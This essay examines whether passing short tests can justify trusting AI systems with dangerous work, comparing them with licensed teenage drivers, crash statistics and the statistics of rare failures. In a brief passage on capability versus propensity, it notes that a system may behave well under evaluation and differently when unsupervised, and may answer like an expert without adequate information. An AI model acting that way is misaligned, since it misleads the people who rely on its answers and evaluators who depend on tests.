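# Trusting AI Systems After Limited Tests: The Comparison with Licensed Drivers and Other People in Dangerous Jobs

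## The argument from the driving licence, and the terms it needs

A driving licence is permission to do a dangerous task unsupervised. An authority grants it after a test and can take it away. In the United States, a sixteen-year-old can earn one, with some restrictions at first, by passing a written exam on the rules of the road and driving briefly with an examiner. She doesn't have to show that she can handle black ice or a burst tyre. Pilots, crane operators and armed police officers get permission for dangerous work in a similar way, though usually after more training.

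AI systems can pass many tests of this kind, but people still hesitate to leave them alone with dangerous work. In *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, Gavran writes that today's systems would easily pass the exams that qualify a learner to drive alone. His explanation for the remaining doubts is that a candidate earns trust both by passing the exam and by being human. He draws a loose parallel with software, where people often accept a human programmer's code after a few tests, but he thinks code from an AI system needs much stronger assurance.

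### The argument in five premises

One response to the puzzle is to drop the doubts. If a short exam is good enough for a teenager, a similar or harder exam ought to be good enough for a machine. Spelled out, this reasoning needs five premises:

1. A short test is enough to trust a person with a dangerous machine.
2. A pass means the same for an AI system as for a person.
3. A clean record so far shows that disasters will be rare.
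4. Whoever can do the task well will do it properly.
5. The harm from one mistaken licence is limited.

Therefore people may trust an AI system that passes.

Custom supports the claim about people, since society already licenses drivers after limited road tests. A writer in Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, observes that parallel parking is the hardest part of the test in most US states, and that some states let parents vouch for their child instead of requiring a road test. The claim that a pass means the same for an AI system extends this confidence to machines. A road test lasts an hour at most, while serious crashes may be years apart, so a defender also needs the clean record, in miles driven or tasks finished without disaster. The examiner sees candidates on their best behaviour, so the argument relies on the premise that ability brings proper conduct with it. Society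 tolerates examiners' mistakes because a bad driver can do only limited damage at a time, and anyone who extends the arrangement to AI has to assume that its failures would be similarly limited.

The more harm a mistaken licence could do, the stronger the evidence for the other four premises must be. If it could do only minor harm, weak evidence is enough, which is roughly why nobody needs a licence to ride a bicycle.

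Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, give this argument some cautious support. They treat a licence as a prediction that the holder will drive safely. For a person, the prediction rests on the driving test and the hope that criminal penalties, liability and insurance premiums will keep the driver careful. For an AI system, a regulator could compare accident statistics, review failures in training as if they were real accidents, and examine the developer's plans for monitoring its cars. The regulator would probably have more evidence than for a person, but people lack the intuitive sense of how far to trust it that they have for predictions about other people. This only partly helps the defender, because accident statistics come from a great deal of driving, and a regulator who relies on them is already using far more evidence than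 the teenager's test provides.

### The same licence as a reason for caution

In 2016 the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece titled "A 16-Year-Old Needs a License. Shouldn't a Self-Driving Car?" In a passage quoted in EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019), it argued that driving tests exist because people differ in skill, and that self-driving systems differ in the same way. It called for each class of vehicle to be licensed only for the situations it could safely handle. *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) had similarly argued that because sensors, maps and software vary from maker to maker, performance on the road will vary too.

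Writers have used the same comparison to argue for both less scrutiny and more, because they start from different levels of regulation. According to GJEL, a law firm that commented on the opinion piece, only eight states and Washington, D.C. had even basic laws on self-driving cars at the time, so a compulsory test would have added scrutiny. If a regulator already asks for crash data over millions of miles, accepting a road test instead would reduce it. GJEL still considered the proposed test too weak and expected the cars to beat sixteen-year-olds by a wide margin, though it offered no data for this.

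Comparing a self-driving car to a teenage driver can also be a way of saying it is dangerous. In Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* (2017), Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, complained that the industry sometimes talked as though it were about to put the safest driver on the road, when the reality was closer to a teenage driver.

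### The human record, read in two directions

A companion argument is based on people's record in dangerous work rather than on tests. In its permissive form, the argument is that people have driven, flown, run reactors and guarded nuclear weapons for decades, often after modest vetting, and the world has come through it well enough, so society can let AI systems do dangerous work too. The restrictive form is that the same record shows people to be remarkably reliable at dangerous tasks, more so than news of accidents suggests, and AI systems are not reliable enough until they match them.

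Both forms of the argument depend on the human record being good, but they differ on why it is good. If the reason is laws, training, engineering and insurance, society might build the same supports around machines. But if people have done well because of things they bring with them, such as fear of injury or long experience of how others behave, their record gives little reason to trust a newcomer that lacks them. Most likely both contributed, and the argument depends on how much each did so in each field.

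Some writers deny that the record is good, at least on the roads. Scientific American put the American toll for 2015 at 38,300 deaths and 4.4 million serious injuries. Alain Kornhauser, a transport engineer at Princeton, told the magazine that with such losses it was worth the risk to let self-driving cars roam more freely and learn faster. Verdict (2016), a legal commentary site, cited similar figures but judged that makers would have to offer cars at least ten times safer than human drivers before the public trusted them. Americans drive so many miles in a year that a death toll of this size is compatible with a low rate of failure per mile, so permissive and restrictive readers can both cite true numbers.

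### How an argument from analogy works, and what defeats one

Every version so far is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source S resembles a target T in known respects and has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The premises never guarantee the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in two columns, and the licence argument fits her layout well.

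| | New human driver (source) | AI driving system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Passes the written exam | Passes the written exam |
| | Completes the examiner's route | Completes the examiner's route |
| Known differences | Has lived among other people for sixteen years | Has learned from data and simulation |
| | Risks injury, fines and prison | Risks none of these |
| Feature to carry over | Drives acceptably when alone | Drives acceptably when alone? |

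The rows of the table show the similarities and differences. The source column raises the harder question of why passing the exam goes together with driving acceptably. Hesse required a causal connection between the properties in that column, and she rejected an analogy once the target was found to lack the source's essential properties or causes. Counting similarities cannot replace checking for that connection. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but most have no obvious bearing on whether a planet has life.

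The argument from the licence therefore depends on what the exam tests. It may test most of what makes a driver safe, in which case a machine that passes has most of what it needs. Or it may test only what a driver must add to the abilities and motives that nearly every sixteen-year-old already has, in which case a machine could pass and still lack most of what it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's causal condition too strict, since a strong statistical correlation can support an analogy even when nobody knows the cause. But a correlation between passing and safe driving among people is evidence only about people, so the defender would still need a reason to expect the same correlation among AI systems.

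Inferences must also be consistent with what people already know about the target, according to Gentner (2025) in *Analogy*. When Sivak and Schoettle wrote in 2015, Google was saying that it had no near-term plans to offer its self-driving car where it snows. People might infer from an experienced driver's pass in fine weather that the driver could manage a blizzard, but anyone who inferred the same about the car would have contradicted Google.

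The strength of the conclusion also matters. Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to think" there was life on other planets. Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen ways in which lightning resembles laboratory electricity, inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can fairly easily support a modest claim like these, such as that an AI driver deserves a supervised trial. In the licence argument, the analogy is used to justify unsupervised work, in place of further experiment.

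### Trust, capability and other terms

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance with something added. People who rely on an alarm clock may feel disappointed when it breaks, but they do not feel betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone involves accepting that one is vulnerable to them and counting on them to be competent and willing to do what one trusts them to do. Philosophers disagree about what kind of willingness this requires. On the least demanding view, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. The licence argument needs only this sense of trust, in which people trust an AI system when they let it act without checking each step because they judge the risk acceptable. The argument does not depend on whether a machine could ever betray anyone.

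Parents sometimes let a teenager drive the family car even though they half expect misuse, because they hope that being trusted will make their child more responsible. The decision to let a young driver go out alone in the first months may rest partly on this hope, rather than on a prediction that the teenager will drive responsibly. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a machine.

Competence and willingness have close counterparts in AI testing. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define a *capability* as what a system can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. A driver who keeps to the speed limit beside an examiner has shown the capability, but may still tend to speed when alone. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluators have mostly measured capabilities. The paper found that systems with similar capabilities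 perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ. One of the tendencies it measured, also familiar in people, was answering like an expert without the necessary information.

*Validity* means that a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. An American eye test for drivers checks how sharply a candidate sees, but not whether she recognises a fallen power line or a flooded road. Sivak and Schoettle remark that this is presumably because all humans are good at recognising such things. A pass therefore supports the conclusion that a person sees well enough to drive, but the same score on the same chart may not support that conclusion for a camera and a computer. Tests are weaker still as proof that something is absent. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability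 or behaviour in an AI system.

*Reliability* is how rarely a system fails over a stated amount of use. A lift that sticks once in ten thousand trips is more reliable than one that sticks once in a hundred, but an inspector who rides each once will probably notice no difference. For safety-critical work, Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, asks for about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. He believes present AI components cannot reach that level. A reliability figure also depends on which failures are counted. Reed and colleagues point out that a self-driving car might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones.

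An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an assistant that picks a flight, pays for it and moves the traveller's meetings is more of an agent than one that only suggests three flights. Sifakis uses "agent" more broadly, to include self-driving cars, chatbots and police officers.

### Who or what would hold the licence

A licence for AI could have three different holders, and aviation has a separate document for each. The pilot holds a licence, the aircraft design has a certificate, and the manufacturer needs approval for how it designs and builds aircraft.

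The argument from the driving licence is about licensing the machine. The 2016 opinion piece proposed a licence for each class of vehicle, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes authorising particular systems for particular settings. California's draft rules applied the licence to the user instead. Fortune (2016) reported that they would have required a licensed driver in every automated car, able to take over at once and answerable for any traffic offence the system committed. Under such a rule, the driving test keeps its usual meaning because a person takes it, but the automated car loses much of its purpose. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, objected that the draft shut out everyone who needs to get around but cannot drive.

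A licence for the developer would depend on how the company designs, tests and corrects its systems, and the authority could withdraw it for careless work even if the latest product had passed every test. The company could also face penalties, as people who hold licences do. Sifakis lists bearing the consequences of one's actions as one of the conditions that people meet and current AI systems do not, but a company can pay damages and lose its right to trade.

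## What a driving licence shows about a new driver

The first premise is that passing a short test is enough reason to trust a person with a dangerous machine. This premise is only about people, so it can be checked against crash records.

### What the examiner checks

Most licensing tests cover eyesight, the rules of the road and vehicle handling. Sivak and Schoettle point out that authorities check eyesight and rules indoors, so only the handling test involves driving. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) describes Ohio's two-part handling test. The candidate first steers around markers, then drives while the examiner scores turns, stops, reversing, signals, lane choice and following distance. Anyone with fewer than 26 error points on each part passes.

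*Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) describes the British practical test as it was at the time. The examiner picked one of several set routes and watched for 48 kinds of fault. A candidate failed for a single fault that involved actual or potential danger, or for more than 15 lesser faults.

Much of what keeps new drivers safe lies outside the test. Ohio makes applicants under 18 hold a learner's permit for at least six months, take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional lessons, and log 50 hours of practice, ten of them at night. Once they have a licence, insurance puts some pressure on them to avoid accidents. According to Straight Arrow News' *How Waymo is changing the playbook for teens learning to drive*, full cover for a policy that includes a teenager averages about $500 a month in the United States, and a teenager's premium typically rises by 45% to 50% after an accident.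 In many states a crash can also halt or reverse a young driver's progress towards full privileges, according to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009), a review for the federal road safety agency.

When Baughan and Sexton wrote, Britain did not require learners to complete any set amount of training or practice, so the test had to do more to make them practise. Most people who fail practise more and retake the test until they pass, and Baughan and Sexton conclude that the test's main function is to get learners to practise. It could do this even if it ranked candidates poorly, as long as it reliably failed those who took it too early.

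### Taking the same test twice

The practical driving test is rather bad at ranking new drivers. In late 1998, researchers asked learners at 20 British test centres to take it twice. Baughan and Simpson first reported the study in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*. The 366 volunteers took their second test within a few days of the first. Neither they nor the second examiner knew the first result until both tests were over.

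Baughan and Sexton report that 64% of candidates got the same result on both tests, 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. At these pass rates, about 52% would have got the same result twice by chance if the two results were unrelated, so 64% is only modestly better than chance. Of the 137 people who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

The examiners were probably not to blame, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton think that many learners book a test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a candidate makes serious faults at random, at an average of λ per test. The chance of a test without a serious fault is then e^(−λ), and the chance that two tests give the same result is

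e^(−2λ) + (1 − e^(−λ))².

A candidate who averages one serious fault per test has a 37% chance of passing, and a 53% chance of getting the same result on two tests. The chance of getting the same result twice rises to 83% for someone who averages one serious fault in ten tests, and to 96% for someone who averages four per test. The test therefore separates good drivers from very bad ones fairly well, but the result for someone in between is close to random.

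Retakes make this worse. On the same model, a candidate who averages one serious fault per test and never improves has about a 75% chance of passing within three attempts. Most real candidates, however, improve between attempts. A longer test would help, because the examiner would see more faults.

### Test results and later crashes

An inconsistent test can still carry some information about safety. Baughan and Sexton matched test records with questionnaires from 29,559 people who had passed about seven months earlier. They found that people who had made more minor faults in the test had more accidents, after adjusting for age, mileage and night driving. Before the adjustment, men with many faults were no more likely than other men to report an accident in their first six months, and the link among women was weak. People with many faults also drove fewer miles and drove less often after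 dark.

So the examiner detects real differences in driving ability, and weaker drivers seem to compensate by driving less. Baughan and Sexton warn that a driver could stop limiting their driving at any time. But everyone in the sample had passed, so the results cannot show how dangerous the people who failed would have been.

The Ohio researchers found a similar modest link. They followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in 2018, and checked police crash reports for those who got licences. Each earlier failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more over the first year, after the researchers adjusted for age, time on a permit, final test score, and local income and education. The differences between age groups were larger.

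| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Ohio drivers licensed at 18 had almost 40% more crashes in a year than those licensed at 16, though all had passed the same road test. Ohio requires lessons and practice only for applicants under 18, and fewer than 1% of older applicants had completed the training. Drivers in their early twenties skipped it too but crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds, perhaps because they were more mature. Walshe and colleagues had no mileage figures, and the youngest drivers face limits on night driving, so part of the gap may reflect how much and when people drove. Poverty may also explain some of it, since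 training, tests and the licence cost a young Ohioan $400 to $550. After adjustment for local income, education and licensing history, the 16-year-olds' crash rate over the year was still 19% below that of the 18-year-olds.

Wisconsin went further and let many teenagers skip the road test. From May 2020, when the pandemic had closed or slowed its offices, the state waived the test for 16- and 17-year-olds who had completed driver education, held a permit for six months, kept a clean record and had a parent's consent. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Driving Skills Test Waiver* (2021) reported 48,100 waivers in the first year, or 85% of those eligible, and no statistically significant difference in crashes or citations. The head of the state's motor vehicle division later told Wisconsin Public Radio that 3.2% of the teenagers with waivers had crashed, compared with 3.9% of those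 who took the test. By August 2023, the Wisconsin DMV (2023) had counted 144,082 waivers and found no negative effect on safety.

This was not a randomised trial, and parents may have been more willing to sign for a careful child. The test would also have stopped very few of these teenagers, because more than 98% of the state's driver education students had passed by their second attempt in 2019. But the result suggests that the road test adds little where a state already requires months of practice. This counts against the first premise, because Wisconsin trusted these teenagers without an examiner's verdict, based on what they had done beforehand.

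### The first months alone

Crash risk rises sharply when new drivers start driving without a supervising adult. Researchers in Virginia fitted cameras and other recording equipment to the family cars of 90 teenagers and followed them from the learner stage through their first year of driving alone. They also recorded 131 parents in the same cars. According to *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from NICHD, the US child health institute that took part in the study, learners had crashes and near misses about as often as adults did. In the first three months after getting a licence, the same teenagers were eight times more likely to have a crash or near miss than in their last three months on a permit. They were also four times more likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard.

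These teenagers can hardly have become worse at handling a car in the week they got their licence, but they no longer had someone beside them watching for hazards or objecting to their speed. They drove more riskily by day and on dry roads than at night or in the wet, so some of the risk was probably due to choice rather than lack of skill. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, also thinks that teenagers cannot learn some skills until they drive alone. A road test takes place with an adult in the passenger seat, which is when new drivers are safest.

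Most studies find that the danger then falls quickly. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak tracked collisions month by month in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers* and found the steepest drop in the first six months. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) describe a classic learning curve in *Learning to Drive Safely*: crash rates are low among supervised learners, peak at licensing, fall rapidly for about six months and then fall more slowly. The Ohio figures work out at about 15 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and about 11 a month over the rest of the year.

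In the Virginia study, however, teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the first year. This may be because the study counted near misses, which police records omit, and new drivers possibly learn to avoid collisions before close calls. But the study followed only 90 teenagers, too few to rule out a moderate fall, and the police records cover far more drivers.

Even with the fall, the first year is dangerous. Ohio's new drivers had about one reported crash for every seven drivers, counting any crash with an injury or at least $1,000 of damage. Williams and colleagues report that 16-year-olds in the United States crash more per mile than drivers of any other age.

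### Whether more training makes safer drivers

If the test misses much of what matters, a better course might teach it. The largest attempt to find out took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The federal road safety agency had experts rate more than 1,700 driving behaviours for their importance to safety. It then built a course of over 70 hours around those rated most important, with simulators, a closed track and some driving at night. A shorter course covered little more than learners needed to pass the licence test, with about 20 hours of instruction off the road and one hour on it.

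The researchers grouped 16,338 student volunteers by sex, grades and family background, then randomly assigned them to the long course (5,464 students), the short course (5,430) or no formal course (5,444). With this many students, they could expect to detect a difference of about 15% in crash rates.

People still disagree about the result. The original report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), found that students from both courses had significantly fewer accidents in their first six months of licensed driving. A 1986 reanalysis counted crashes among all the students assigned to each group, whether or not they had a licence, and found that those assigned to the long course were more likely to crash than those assigned to no course.

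Both findings can be true. Trained students got their licences sooner, which put more young drivers on the road. Among licence holders, the students with no course drove more than the trained ones, so a comparison of licence holders alone no longer compares random groups. Williams and colleagues favour counting everyone assigned, though Williams co-authored the 1986 reanalysis. Walshe and colleagues are more sympathetic to training. They cite a 2011 analysis that put the six-month reduction in crashes at 13.1%, and note that the trial came before today's training standards.

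For the public, counting crashes among everyone assigned is the better measure, because it includes the extra crashes from earlier licensing. The first premise is about how safe a licence holder is, so a fair comparison per driver or per mile would be more useful there, but the DeKalb data don't allow one. In every analysis, though, the short course did at least as well as the long one, so some fifty extra hours of carefully designed training had no measurable benefit.

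Later randomised trials were much smaller. An Australian trial divided about 800 young men among four groups, and a New Zealand trial used 788 students. Neither found a difference in crashes, but with about 200 drivers in each group, the Australian trial could have detected only a very large effect. In Sweden, learners with professional instruction had more collisions than the comparison group in the first year and fewer in the second, with no difference overall.

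Studies without random assignment report more favourable results for driver training. Denmark introduced compulsory step-by-step instruction in 1986, and crashes then fell by 35% among the drivers it affected, compared with 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54. In Oregon, the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, compared the records of 94,342 teenagers and found 4.3% fewer collisions among those who had taken driver education. Teenagers who choose a course may already be more careful, which could easily explain a difference of 4.3%.

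Williams and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the weak results. Courses are short and spend most of their time on basic handling, while friends, motives and attitudes shape how teenagers drive afterwards. An Australian review from 2001, which they quote, found considerable evidence that teaching learners advanced skills such as skid control may raise their crash risk, particularly among young men. The effect of training is still an open question, and *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a plan to randomly assign 999 Pennsylvania learners to professional lessons, online hazard training or an online course that does not teach hazard skills, and to follow them for six months after licensing.

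### Graduated licensing

American states have had more success by controlling when and how beginners drive. Under graduated licensing, a young person first gets a permit to drive with a supervisor, then a restricted licence to drive alone, usually with limits on night driving, young passengers or both. Drivers who get through this period without serious trouble receive a full licence. Sivak and Schoettle explain the reasoning with the example of mobile phones, which most states ban for drivers with restricted licences. A beginner needs full attention just to control the car, and copes better with distraction once control has become automatic.

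All fifty states and Washington, D.C. adopted graduated licensing laws between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). The laws cut fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds by 8% to 14%, according to research summarised in the release. Stricter laws seem to work better. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor, after using drivers aged 30 to 59 to allow for other changes on the roads.

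These studies stop at age 17, so they could miss crashes that the laws only postpone. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, JAMA, 2011) followed the effect up to age 19. It used quarterly figures from every state for 1986 to 2007, and compared periods when states limited both night driving and passengers to periods when they limited neither. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer fatal crashes per person under the stronger laws.

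| Age | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16–19 together | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

Fatal crashes were 26% lower among 16-year-olds and 12% higher among 18-year-olds. For all four ages together, the 3% difference could easily be due to chance. The study left the cause of the rise at 18 to future research. Some teenagers may wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start driving with little practice. Others may go through every stage but reach 18 with less experience of driving at night or with friends in the car.

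Later evidence fits the idea that some teenagers wait to get a licence, but doesn't prove it. Ohio's 18-year-old beginners, who are exempt from the requirements, had the highest crash rates in the state's sample. In New Jersey, where beginners aged 17 to 20 start on an intermediate licence, *Young driver crash rates by licensing age, driving experience, and license phase* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) found the highest first-month crash rates among the youngest, as one would expect if age and inexperience were the main causes. In Queensland, Australia, where people start driving later, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* found that single-vehicle crashes per novice licence fell by 11.5% a year after the state brought in a new graduated system, though other changes in those years may have contributed.

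Some of the benefit comes from keeping beginners off the road. In 1993, Louisiana began to require a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, from anyone who wanted a licence at 15. This unintentionally cut the number of 15-year-olds with licences by about a third. Williams and colleagues report that crashes per 15-year-old resident fell by 11% to 20%. They also report that crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose, so the licence had not become a better sign of a safe driver.

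### The risk that society accepts

Authorities know roughly how often next year's new drivers will crash, and they license them anyway. They could prevent some of these crashes by raising the minimum age, but teenagers would lose the freedom to get to work, school and friends. Even then, new drivers would have to gain experience of driving alone, and they would drive badly at first. The risk is tolerable because a new driver controls one car at a time, insurers pay for much of the damage, and the crash rate drops within months.

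A licence therefore marks the point at which society lets someone with months of practice, and something to lose, finish learning on public roads. It does not certify that the holder is safe. The first premise holds in that limited sense, but the examiner's half-hour in the car is only a small part of the reason. Anyone who cites the licence as a precedent for AI can claim only that society sometimes lets an unproven driver begin, and must then show that the AI system would improve as quickly as a new driver does.

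## How much a run of successes says about rare failures

New drivers get their licences based on months of practice and what authorities already know about beginners. Someone who wants to trust an AI system usually points instead to its record, such as a million miles driven or a thousand tasks finished without disaster. The third premise of the licence argument is that a clean record shows disasters will be rare. That depends mainly on how long the record is and how rare the disasters need to be.

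### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, one trial doesn't affect the next, and the trials are typical of later use. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at the value of p for which that luck has a probability of 5%:

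(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and it takes 3,000 such trials to bring the bound down to 0.1%. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

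The standard error, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, is misleading here because its usual formula gives zero when every trial succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns AI evaluators about this, since a perfect score in a sample does not establish that the true probability of success is one.

### What ten miles of driving can show

If a driving test covers ten miles and each mile counts as a trial, the upper bound for a candidate who has no fatal crash is 3/10, or 0.3 fatal crashes per mile. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The absence of deaths during the test therefore cannot rule out a fatal crash rate 30 million times the normal one.

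An examiner also notices faults such as late braking and missed mirror checks, and the British data showed that these faults are somewhat related to later accidents. But nobody can estimate a death rate from them without knowing how such faults relate to deaths among human drivers, and that knowledge comes from outside the test.

Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier evidence with new results, makes it possible to compare the two contributions. In one simple version, the earlier evidence counts as extra driving:

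estimated rate = (earlier deaths + new deaths) / (earlier miles + new miles).

Suppose the authority's knowledge of human drivers is equivalent to having observed one death in 100 million miles. After a candidate drives ten miles without a death, the estimate falls to one death in 100,000,010 miles, a change of one part in ten million. If the authority instead knew nothing about the driver and began by treating every possible rate of deaths per mile as equally likely, its estimate after the same ten miles would be one death in 12 miles. Nearly all the confidence in the human candidate therefore comes from prior knowledge of people.

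### RAND's 275 million miles

A self-driving car has to build up more of its own record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how far such cars would have to drive. They wrote R for the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and C for the level of confidence:

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

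That is the easiest case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% and to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers. The distance in the last row of the table gives an 80% chance of detecting that improvement if it is real.

| What the cars must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
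|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testing takes so many miles because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures counted. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96deaths, which human drivers would cause over 8.8 billion miles. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, and if the cars were only 5% better than people, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

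Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 200 times the rate for human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven far more miles.

The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair, because deaths in the same car are not independent failures. But with the blog's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, counting crashes lowers the human failure rate by only about 8%, so the cars would need slightly more miles to show that they match it. The choice of confidence level matters more. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and using that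 level here would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

Counting injuries or crashes would be much quicker, as the table shows, and a defender could propose to infer the death rate from them. This works if the same proportion of crashes is fatal for machines as for people. That may not be true. Reed and colleagues give the example of a car that has fewer accidents but more fatal ones, for which a crash count would be misleading. The human benchmark has also changed over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall since then to better vehicles.

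They conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They recommend simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and they expect some uncertainty to remain. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), Reddy, Nassif and colleagues at Imperial College London also doubt that national collision statistics alone could show before deployment that the cars reduce risk. They propose scoring cars in simulated scenarios on qualities such as anticipation and caution, using thresholds taken from good driving.

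The question is still open in public debate. In December 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier presented two opposing views of self-driving cars in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon argued for rapid expansion, comparing the cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early. Two other writers found the deaths in current trials disturbing. Schneier found both sides compelling and cited the RAND paper's argument that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers will not be enough. Doctors can stop a trial early when the effect is large and the outcome is common, so the surgeon's comparison suits injuries better than deaths, which are rarer.

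### Software that is too reliable to test

Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than twenty years before the RAND report. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that aviation standards allow about one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical systems and about one in a billion for the most critical. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to support the strictest target. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand computers running at once.

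Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. One is to plot how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. They found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most versions give. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were unrelated, two versions would very rarely fail together. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same hard part of a problem, and confirming that the versions fail independently would take an equally impossible amount of testing.

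In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the software then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing works out as

t / (t + s).

The chance that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of running a billion more. An observer who ends up confident that it will run a billion hours must have been nearly confident of that at the start.

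That initial confidence can legitimately come from mathematical proofs, from the way engineers built the software or from the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence, even combined with testing, fell well short of what the strictest targets require. Passengers nevertheless fly every day in aircraft that depend on this kind of software. Aviation authorities rely heavily on evidence about design and development and don't wait for statistical proof. Lohn quotes a warning in an aviation standard that the likelihood of software errors cannot be quantified like that of random hardware failures.

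Society already trusts some software, as it trusts drivers, for reasons that a final test could not provide. Equivalent reasons are harder to find for an AI system. Lohn gives the example of automatic braking. In conventional software, the designer decides beforehand how the brakes will respond to each sensor reading, and reviewers can check those decisions in the code. An AI system determines its response in use, after certification.

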